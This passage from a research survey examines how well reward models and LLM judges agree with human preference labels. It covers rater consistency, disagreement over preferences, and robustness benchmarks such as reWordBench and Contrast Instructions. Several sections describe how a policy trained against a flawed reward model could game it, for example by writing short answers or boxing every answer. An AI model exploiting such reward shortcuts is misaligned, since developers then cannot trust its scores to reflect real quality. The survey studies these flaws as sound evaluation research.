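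On some tasks, matching the rate at which raters agree with each other is not much of an achievement. For open questions, a rule that always picks the shorter response matched the raters 61.6% of the time. That is more often than the raters matched each other, and more often than Llama matched them (58.5%). But the rule ignores the content of the responses, and a policy trained against it would learn to write as little as possible.

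Most public preference data is in English, but Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on Chinese responses in *TaP*. Three doctoral students, all native Chinese speakers, labelled 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 76.7% to 80.0% of the pairs. Six language models, including GPT-4, labelled the same pairs. A model and a student agreed on 74.3% to 90.3% of them, averaging 83%, and any two models agreed on 90% to 96%.

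Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences, but agreement depended heavily on the student. One student agreed with the models 87% of the time on average, and another only 78%. The first student agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of pairs but with the other two students on only 79% and 80%. The models may agree with each other so often because they all choose the labels that most people would. They may also share tendencies that people don't have, as the two judges in Gehrmann's summary experiment apparently did.

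These figures don't show that Chinese speakers agree more than English speakers. The three students had similar academic interests, and the responses came from 65 models with between 0.5 billion and 236 billion parameters, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight scalar reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected using human labels, language models and earlier reward models. They compared three of the eight with human judgment on a private set of pairs. Agreement was 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 75.6% for the 4-billion model and 81.2% for the 8-billion model. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached 74.3%. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs or how often people agreed with each other, so 81.2% could be close to the highest achievable rate or well below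 it.

The public test PPE Preference provides a partial check. It contains about 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On this test, the three reward models scored 67.6%, 69.5% and 77.3%, and GPT-4o scored 67.7%. Every score is three to seven points lower than on the private set, but the four models rank in the same order, so the ranking looks more trustworthy than the percentages.

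*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with votes from the same website. One is a proprietary model that Arena, which runs the site, trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other is a public Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, built on a different language model from the one that reached 81.2%. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear human winner.

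| Type of request | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of four to eight points. Even so, the proprietary model predicts votes clearly better on mathematics than on the other topics, probably because visitors can often tell whether a mathematical answer is right.

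The public model's low scores are surprising, since it had scored 70.6% on PPE Preference, which also consists of Arena votes. The DualEval pairs may be harder, for example because the competing responses are closer in quality. The proprietary model scored much higher on them, but it is larger and was trained on millions of human votes, so it may have learned more about what the site's visitors like. Neither model can be compared with a human agreement rate, because visitors vote on their own conversations and nobody else normally labels them.

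Reward models with similar pairwise accuracy can rank language models very differently. Li and colleagues used each reward model to score responses from 18 language models and ranked the language models by those scores. On expert-knowledge questions, the proprietary model was only six points more accurate than the public one, but its ranking correlated at 0.87 with Arena's public leaderboard, compared with 0.25 for the public model's ranking. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions, so the public model's errors probably favour some language models over others. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish such systematic errors from random ones. The comparison favours the proprietary model, however, because that model was built to predict the same kind of votes that the leaderboard reflects.

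### Why the figures are hard to compare

The table below puts the human and model figures side by side.

| Study | Task and pairs | Raters | Human–human | Model–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | News summaries | Trained contractors | 66.9% | 62.4% and 66.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Varied requests, mostly in English | Screened contractors | 72.6% | 72.4%, or 69.6% on held-out raters |
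| Lyu and colleagues | 11 English tasks, 1,752 pairs, ties kept | Screened crowdworkers | 67.0% | 66.2% for the best judge alone, 69.4% with the best method per task |
| Jin and colleagues | Chinese academic subjects, 300 pairs, ties kept | Three doctoral students | 76.7% to 80.0% | 74.3% to 90.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Private test set | Human judges | None given | 71.0% to 81.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Four types of request, 120 to 376 pairs each, ties dropped | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | None given | 71.5% to 87.5% (proprietary), 57.3% to 70.8% (public) |

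The studies differ in ways that can change a figure by ten points or more, so the rise in the last column from 66% in 2020 to 87% in 2026 may not reflect steady progress.

**Ties.** Suppose two raters each call 10% of pairs a tie, and agree on 75% of the pairs on which both have a preference. A study that drops ties will report 75% agreement, while one that keeps them will report about 62% if the raters call ties independently and about 78% if they call ties on the same pairs. Keeping ties also puts scalar reward models at a disadvantage, because they almost never give two responses exactly the same score and so get nearly every tie wrong.

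Agreement depends partly on how hard the pairs are to judge. In the Reddit study, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient contractors on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Reward models vary even more. The one that scored 66.5% on news summaries chose correctly 97.2% of the time when the alternative was the same summary with the people's roles reversed. When both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, the team's reward models agreed with contractors only 62% of the time. Those pairs are the closest to what a reward model scores during policy training, so a high score on easier pairs can be misleading.

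Lyu and colleagues compared each rater with the most common label among three others, while the InstructGPT figure is how often contractors agreed with each other. Majority labels are easier to match, so if Lyu and colleagues had compared raters one to one, their 67.0% would probably have been lower and the gap between the two studies wider.

Many well-known benchmark scores don't measure agreement with people. Liu and colleagues note that most benchmarks for reward models use synthetic or automatic labels, and PPE Preference is an exception. In the RMB benchmark, GPT-4 rated the responses and people checked the quality of the data. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use questions with known answers, and RM-Bench uses pairs in which one response contains a small planted error. The Skywork model that scored 77.3% on PPE Preference scored 92.8% on RM-Bench.

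Which model scores higher can depend on where the labels come from. Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of several strong language models into a single judge. It beat the same Skywork model by 89.6% to 83.4% on PPE Correctness, which tests how well a model recognises correct answers. It lost slightly, by 75.7% to 77.3%, on PPE Preference, which tests how well a model predicts what people would choose.

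In DualEval, Li and colleagues report that their ranking method reproduces the reward model's verdicts on 68% to 81% of Arena comparisons. The calculation uses no human votes, so the figure does not measure human agreement, although readers could easily mistake it for that.

### When a reward model contradicts its training labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model often fails to reproduce the human labels it was trained on. It defines "alignment resistance" as the share of pairs in the preference dataset for which the trained reward model gives a higher score to the response that the human rater rejected. Resistance was 26% for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, measured on 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had released and the model had trained on. The abstract seems to apply this figure only to pairs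 where a language model also disagreed with the human label, but the definition and the detailed results cover all pairs.

An earlier version of the reward model, which had not been trained on this dataset, agreed with 57% of the human labels. The later version agreed with 74%, although on 8% of all pairs it disagreed with a human label that the earlier version had matched.

A good reward model should contradict some of its training labels, because a model that reproduced every label would also have learned its raters' mistakes. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, as InstructGPT's contractors did, a model that always gave the majority label would contradict between 16% and 27% of individual labels.

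Revel and colleagues looked for signs of such mistakes by having GPT-4 Turbo judge which responses were helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model tended to reject the same labels, even though different organisations had trained them. The researchers attribute part of the resistance to noise in the dataset. That is plausible, but the two models could also share a bias.

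One way to tell these explanations apart is to have people recheck the labels. Liu and colleagues did this with pairs from public datasets whose labels they had reversed because two of their reward models ranked the responses the other way. Human raters who saw a random sample of these pairs agreed with the reversed labels 92% of the time. When an older, weaker reward model was used to select which labels to reverse, raters agreed with the reversed labels only 57% of the time. Most of the original labels had probably come from language models, so the 92% may not apply to a dataset like Anthropic's, where people chose the labels.

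## Is disagreement between raters just noise?

A researcher who treats disagreement between raters as noise assumes that they share one true preference and that some of them got it wrong. Standard training relies on the same assumption. Developers often reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote, so a three-to-one split has the same effect on the reward model as a unanimous one. Even if they keep every label, the Bradley–Terry model treats a split as chance variation around a single difference in score between the two responses.

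Disagreement between raters fits the idea of random error only when the raters have no firm view and would answer differently on another day. Other raters disagree because they read the task differently, for example when the prompt is ambiguous, or because they understand the task in the same way but want different things from the answer.

### What repeated judgments can show

Researchers can separate these explanations only by collecting repeated labels from the same rater. They ask the person to judge the same pair again, after a delay and with the earlier answer hidden. Intra-rater agreement is the share of pairs on which the person makes the same choice both times.

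Suppose two raters disagree with each other on 35% of pairs, and each disagrees with their own earlier choice on 20% when they judge the same pairs again. The additional 15 percentage points of disagreement between the raters must come from lasting differences between people.

To see why, take one pair of responses and give each rater some probability of choosing the first. Let $m$ be the average of these probabilities across raters and $V$ their variance. As in the derivation of the agreement ceiling, two raters agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. For one rater who judges the pair twice,

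$$\text{agreement with oneself} = m^2 + (1-m)^2 + 2V$$

If disagreement is just noise, every rater has the same probability of picking a given response, $V$ is zero, and raters agree with themselves no more often than with each other. Repeated labels from the same raters can therefore distinguish the two populations that the Bradley–Terry model scores alike. If everyone picks the first response 73% of the time, raters agree with themselves and with each other 61% of the time. If 73% of people always pick it and the rest never do, raters still agree with each other 61% of the time, but they agree with themselves 100% of the time.

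Asking raters the same question twice doesn't show whether they disagree because they interpret it differently or because they want different things. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will repeat their choices as reliably as someone who always takes it to mean comforting. To separate the two causes, the researcher could specify what the user wanted and ask everyone again. If agreement between raters then rose from 65% to 72%, while raters' agreement with themselves stayed at 80%, different interpretations would account for at least seven points of the original 15-point gap.

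### Three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used personal details that a chatbot with a memory might have stored, and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again.

| First judgment | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
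|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These rates are low given that people were judging answers to their own questions and presumably knew what they wanted. A language model had also selected the pairs that differed most in substance, so they weren't near-duplicates. Some of the 24 mismatches may be mild, however, because switching to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent.

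If we treat a person's two sessions as two raters, the earlier formula gives an agreement ceiling for a model predicting that person's choices. With 68% agreement between sessions, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%, however much the model knows about that person. For the "much better" choices, it is between 74% and 85%.

Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where a participant had called one option "much better", which left 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed their quality checks. Their own reward model predicted 72.8% of these choices, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. The best score is close to the lowest possible value for the maximum achievable accuracy, so there may be little left to gain on these pairs.

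Leaving out the slight preferences makes the test cleaner but easier, and the 72.8% doesn't cover the close pairs that matter most in training. The evidence for leaving them out is also weak, because the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% has a standard error of about 11 points and could be due to chance.

The pattern is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a smaller gap in quality makes choices less repeatable, so some disagreement looks like noise. We can't tell how much from this study, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else labelled the same pairs.

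### Raters without a preference

Random error is error about something, and a rater may have no preference to be wrong about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take this idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four categories, each with its own remedy:

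- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no preference and answers because the task demands it. Developers should drop these labels or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form another in a different context. The label carries some information, but the developer should improve the question.
- **Measurement artifact:** the rater misread the response or misunderstood the task. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
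- **Genuine preference:** the label reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled. Only these labels are fit to train on as they stand.

The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a public dataset in which people talk to language models and score the responses out of 100. They first found 136 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to what looked like the same exchange. In 71 of these, the prompt or the response turned out to differ. Only 44 had the same prompt, response and model.

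One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the first case as a non-attitude and the second as a constructed preference, because a reader could see the answer about West as either balanced or evasive. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

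They classified the cases by reading them, without asking the raters. They generally called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it. All 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like went into that category. They take the close match between content and category as support for the scheme, but they had assigned the categories partly by content. There are also other explanations for the greeting. For instance, if the person scored it next to other models' replies, 10 and 100 could both be sensible relative scores.

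The 44 cases also can't show how often people change their minds, because a pair's scores had to differ by 15 points for it to be included. The paper estimates how common such differences are among similar exchanges, but it gives 19.9% in the main text and 54.9% in an appendix for the same similarity threshold. The lower figure, and possibly the higher one, counts pairs with different responses, which a person may have good reason to score differently.

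A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For three pairs of requests treated as equivalent, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to one about manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That gap is hard to defend as a considered judgment, but a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and disabling a shutdown system is arguably worse than ignoring an alarm.

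Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were harmless noise, removing those raters would have left the averages about the same. However, the measure of inconsistency is questionable. It starts from how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, so a rater who separates mild requests from serious ones can look inconsistent. The filter may therefore remove some of the most discerning raters along with the careless ones.

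### Ambiguous tasks and different tastes

Many disagreements have an obvious possible cause in the responses themselves. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response for helpfulness. Raters favoured different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the team excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

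The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares below overlap.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
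| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is underspecified. One response described itself as a database server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A rater's choice depends on what they think the user meant, and a clearer prompt would probably resolve the disagreement. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Raters can understand that question and still want answers of different lengths.

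Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. Errors that some raters notice and others miss are the category closest to the usual idea of noise, and they account for a minority of cases in both datasets.

The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that raters usually had something reasonable to disagree about. Each person judged a pair only once, so we can't tell whether someone who chose the 53-word answer about necklaces would choose the longer one three days later. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, and they agreed only moderately on how to categorize them. When three of them separately labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

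### How reward models score disputed responses

A reward model could reflect a split among raters by giving the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens by training a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the raters' combined score for each response. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When raters strongly favoured opposite responses, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties.

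In the researchers' Bradley–Terry models, a small gap between two responses' scores was not a sign that raters disagreed about them. The researchers tested this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Ranking pairs by how small their gap was scored between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training the models on every rater's label instead of the majority vote didn't help. A policy trained against such a model is therefore rewarded about as strongly for one style when people are divided over it as when they all want it.

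Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and compared the average human rating with the scores of six reward models. The average correlation was 0.330 over all the responses, but only 0.175 on the 60 with the highest entropy, meaning those whose ratings were spread most evenly over the five options. On the 30 highest-entropy responses, it was −0.073.

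Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reward models track human judgment less well where people disagree, but that interpretation has a statistical problem. If raters spread themselves evenly over the five options, their average has to be 3. The most disputed responses therefore tend to have similar averages, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even when the model is just as accurate. Similarly, height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general, but hardly at all among adults between 174 and 176 centimetres tall.

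A standard formula shows how large the effect could be. If the original correlation is $r$ and the spread of human averages shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original size, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Setting $r = 0.330$ and $r' = 0.175$ gives $u \approx 0.51$. So if the averages of the 60 disputed responses were about half as spread out as those of all 750, the narrower range would explain the entire fall in correlation. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, but the researchers used rank correlations.

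Another of their analyses suggests the effect is large in practice. They selected responses with similar average ratings, regardless of how much people disagreed about them. Keeping the 80% of responses whose averages were closest together lowered the correlation to 0.183, and keeping 40% lowered it to 0.096. When they instead made the selection separately for each request, which preserves the differences between requests, the correlation barely changed (0.300 at 40%).

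The human averages are also less precise for disputed responses. With 25 ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average has a standard error of 0.28, which is large if the true averages differ by only a few tenths of a point. With only 60 responses, the correlation for a single reward model is imprecise too, with a standard error of about 0.13.

The result also depends on how researchers define disagreement. Jiang and colleagues tried six measures. On the 60 most disputed responses, five gave correlations between 0.081 and 0.175. The sixth, the share of raters who didn't choose the most common rating, gave 0.322, almost the same as for the full set. A better test would compare disputed and undisputed responses with the same range of average ratings. Until someone runs that test, the gaps Zhang and colleagues measured are stronger evidence that reward models overlook disagreement, because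 they don't rely on a correlation over a narrow range of average ratings.

### Predicting the spread

Even if a Bradley–Terry model learned to give disputed pairs a gap of zero, that gap wouldn't show whether raters were indifferent or evenly split, with half strongly preferring each response. Distributional reward models are meant to distinguish these cases by predicting how raters' judgments will vary.

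Zhang and colleagues built two kinds. Their mean–variance model gives each response a bell curve of possible scores, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in place of a single number. The difference between responses $A$ and $B$ is then also a bell curve, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The correlation $\rho$ reflects that a person who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, the researchers set it according to the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who chose that answer, and training brings these predictions closer to the actual shares.

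Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the standard deviation of the difference in their scores is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call the pair a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts 20% ties, with 23% of raters strongly preferring each response. A Bradley–Terry model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

The second kind is a classifier that predicts what share of raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if it predicts many 1s and 5s. The table compares both kinds with the standard models and with an earlier mean–variance method that did not account for ties or the strength of preferences. All the models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

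| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC for disputed pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC for disputed pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean–variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean–variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
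| Classifier | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean–variance model predicts individual raters' choices as well as a Bradley–Terry model does, and it can also predict, with modest accuracy, which pairs raters will disagree on. Even the classifier ranks a disputed pair above an undisputed one only 65% of the time. Such predictions may still be useful, since the alternative is to pay several people to label every new pair.

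However, these models learn from one judgment per rater, so a wide predicted spread doesn't show whether individual raters are inconsistent or split into two firm camps. If they are inconsistent, a developer training a policy can average over more labels to find out which response people tend to prefer. If they are split, more labels only give a better estimate of each camp's size, and the developer has to decide whom the policy should please or whether it should ask the user.

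Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores responses to real users' requests. They ran it on responses from five leading models and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied with a request that others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. In six of those, one model had asked the user for clarification, and that model lost in five of the six. Training a model to refuse or to ask in such cases would lower its benchmark score, even though people disagree about which behaviour is better.

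## Does a reward model respond to meaning or to wording?

A reward model can agree with raters for poor reasons, such as favoring long or neatly formatted responses, and testing it on held-out pairs with the same patterns won't reveal this. To find such shortcuts, researchers edit a prompt or response, knowing in advance whether the edit should change which response is better, and check whether the model's scores match.

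An invariance test makes an edit that preserves the meaning, or at least doesn't change which response is better, so the reward model's verdict should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes a small edit that changes the correct verdict, so the model's verdict should change too. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applies both tests to process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning. Rephrasing a step or making it wordier should leave the reward unchanged, while inserting an invented step or attaching the reasoning to a different question should lower it substantially.

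A reward model can easily be insensitive to irrelevant edits or sensitive to relevant ones without being both. A model that gave every response the same score would pass every invariance test and fail every sensitivity test. A model that assigned a random score to each exact string would reverse about half its verdicts after any edit, whether or not the edit mattered. The judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* were closer to the same-score model, since they were much better at keeping their verdicts when an edit didn't matter than at changing them when it did.

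These tests need few or no new human labels, but somebody has to decide which edits shouldn't matter, and the answer isn't always obvious. Length was the most common cause of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues read, and a person can reasonably prefer a shorter answer even when both answers mean the same thing. The most convincing tests use edits that hardly anyone would care about, or make the same edit to both responses.

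### reWordBench

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten reward models with 28 kinds of edit. They started from RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs on which leading models had reached 95% accuracy or more, and chose models from the top of its leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were scalar models with 3 billion to 27 billion parameters, and three were generative models with 8 billion or 70 billion. The edits fall into three groups:

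- Nine follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, adding spaces around punctuation, or appending a random web address.
- Ten imitate noise in real inputs. They include typos, paraphrases by a language model, and translation into Spanish and back five times.
- Nine target particular subjects. For instance, one renames the variables in Python code, and another puts a jailbreak (text meant to talk a model out of its safety rules) in front of a harmful request.

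One prompt is a request for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred response is "Dolphin and shark," while the rejected response lists three animals (sharks, whales and dolphins). After paraphrasing, the prompt is a request for two species that inhabit the sea, and the preferred response is "Shark and dolphin." The rejected response still lists three animals, so the reward model should still score the preferred response higher.

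The researchers compared rankings because raw scores can change for good reasons. Twenty stray quotation marks make a response uglier, and a slightly lower score may be fair. But if both responses get the same quotation marks, their order should hold. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and a tilde for edited text, the requirement is

$$r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_w) > r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_l)$$

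This test is easy to pass because it checks only how the model ranks two responses, not the scores it gives them. Suppose quotation marks added three points to any response. Two quoted responses would keep their ranking, so the model would pass, yet a policy trained against it could gain three points by putting everything in quotation marks. Wu and colleagues found that some edits with little effect on accuracy changed the raw scores drastically, and they regard the accuracy results as a lower bound on the problem.

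The edits substantially reduced accuracy for both scalar and generative models, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The more contrived edits usually reduced accuracy most, often pushing it below the 50% expected from guessing, but naturalistic edits also caused large drops. The scalar model that led on the original pairs lost its lead on 18 of the 28 edits. This may matter less than it seems, because the seven models compared all came from the top of one leaderboard and small changes could have reordered them.

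Some of the drop comes from flaws in the edits themselves. Deleting a random word can turn the preferred answer into "Dolphin shark.", and converting it to speech and back can produce "Dolphin in Shark.", which a rater might fairly mark down. Two edits put the prompt in a letter-substitution cipher, so a model that can't decode it can't judge whether the responses answer the prompt. The researchers checked only a small number of the machine-written edits by hand.

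### The boxed answers

The mathematics pairs in RewardBench give the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Every preferred solution puts its final answer in a box made with the typesetting language LaTeX, and every rejected solution puts it after the header "# Answer". In one problem, a triangle is inscribed in a circle with side AB as the diameter, and angle A is 14°. Angle C is a right angle, so angle B is 180° − 90° − 14° = 76°. The preferred solution has 76° in a box, and the rejected one has 90 after the header.

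A model could therefore get every pair right by choosing the answer in the box. Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, putting the wrong answer in the box and the right one after the header. In the example they report, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

A simple calculation gives an estimate of how much the model relied on format. Suppose format alone decides a share $f$ of the pairs, and the model scores the rest on their mathematics, getting a share $a$ of them right. Its accuracy is $f + (1-f)a$ before the swap and $(1-f)a$ after it. The difference is $f$, so format decided about 22% of the pairs, and the model got $0.73/0.78$, or about 94%, of the others right. If the box had appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, the model would have scored about 84%, so the original benchmark overstated its ability by about 11 points. In reality, format and mathematics probably both affect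 every score, and the swap did lower the scores of correct solutions and raise those of wrong ones.

A policy trained against this model would probably learn to box all its answers. The box would then no longer help the reward model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as it did on the benchmark.

### Weaker verdicts and targeted rewrites

An edit can weaken a reward model's preference without reversing it. If the edit shrinks the gap between two scores from 2.0 to 0.2, the Bradley–Terry probability falls from 88% to 55%, but pairwise accuracy stays the same. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) test for this weakening in *Reward Auditor*. For each pair, they calculate the probability that the model gives to the preferred response before and after an edit, and record the difference. They then randomly flip the signs of these differences many times to see how often chance would produce an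 average drop this large.

With enough pairs, even a trivial fall in confidence becomes statistically significant. The model therefore fails only if the fall is significant and its average, divided by the standard deviation of the differences, exceeds a margin the user chooses. Zang and colleagues apply the test to ten kinds of edit and correct for running several tests. Because the test relies on an average, it could miss an edit that changed many verdicts but made the model more confident on half the pairs and less confident on the other half.

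*Reward Auditor* and reWordBench both use edits chosen in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for a paraphrase that reverses a correct verdict, guided by gradients, which indicate how changes to the text would affect the score. The search runs for up to 15 rounds, and the models tested include two from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family. It tests whether a damaging paraphrase exists, whereas reWordBench measures how much damage a typical one does. The worst case matters as well as the typical one because training a policy is also a search for text that scores highly, and it may find wordings that a random sample of paraphrases would miss.

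### Contrast Instructions

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Contrast Instructions, the first widely discussed sensitivity test for reward models. The benchmark pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

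Each of the $N$ test items has two prompts, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and the response people preferred for each, $y_A$ and $y_B$. Response consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the right response to a prompt a higher score than the response that belongs to the other prompt:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_A,y_A) > r(x_A,y_B)\,\right]$$

Instruction consistency keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt:

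$$C_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_A,y_A) > r(x_B,y_A)\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50% on both measures. Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on four datasets covering question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases. The reward models averaged 53.6% on response consistency, compared with 82.8% for people, and 49.4% on instruction consistency, compared with 81.7% for people.

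The human score comes from a majority vote by three of the authors on 100 randomly selected items. They knew what the test was for, and a majority of three is usually more accurate than one person, so an ordinary rater would probably score lower. But the standard error for a sample of 100 is about four points, which is small compared with the gap of about 30 points.

The instruction consistency figure is harder to interpret because it compares scores across prompts, and training on ordinary preference pairs doesn't constrain how those scores compare. A reward model could therefore predict raters perfectly and still score 50% or less on this measure. Response consistency compares two responses to the same prompt, so the 53.6% result is a real failure.

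The same models scored 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from the four datasets. The scores probably differ because both responses in an ordinary pair answer the same prompt, so a model can often pick the better one by general quality, such as fluent writing. In Contrast Instructions, the two responses are good answers to different questions, and the model has to match each response to its question. Training on examples in the Contrast Instructions format raised response consistency to 64.2% but ordinary accuracy only to 76.6%, so the improvement would have been hard to notice from ordinary accuracy alone.

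Shen and colleagues then trained two chatbots on questions from the Stack Exchange websites, one with a standard reward model and one with a reward model also trained on contrast examples. Human raters judged the answers to 500 questions. The second chatbot scored 57.8% for usefulness against 50.9% for the first, a statistically significant gain. Relevance (92.2% against 92.4%) and factual accuracy (50.0% against 49.1%) barely changed. The gain in usefulness may come as much from the extra training examples as from consistency, since the experiment changed both.

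Reward models have improved a great deal since then. The best Skywork model that Liu and colleagues tested scored above 90% on RM-Bench, where the planted errors are also small differences between responses. Although RM-Bench doesn't test whether a response fits its prompt, near-random performance by a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is no longer a good guide to what reward models can do.

### Video reward models and the order of frames

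Changing exactly one thing about a written response is hard, because correcting a fact can also alter its length or tone. Video gives researchers more control. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) contains 8,000 pairs of AI-generated videos, each made up of an original and a deliberately worse version. It covers eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs for each. The researchers tested nine video reward models and also asked people to judge 45 pairs of each kind, plus eight control pairs per kind that showed the same clip twice. People rated all 64 control pairs as ties.

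| Change to the original video | Median reward model | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut into six segments and shuffled | 47.7% | 60.8% | 100% |
| A few frames held, so that motion stutters | 39.8% | 71.6% | 93% |
| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 56.8% | 84.7% | 100% |
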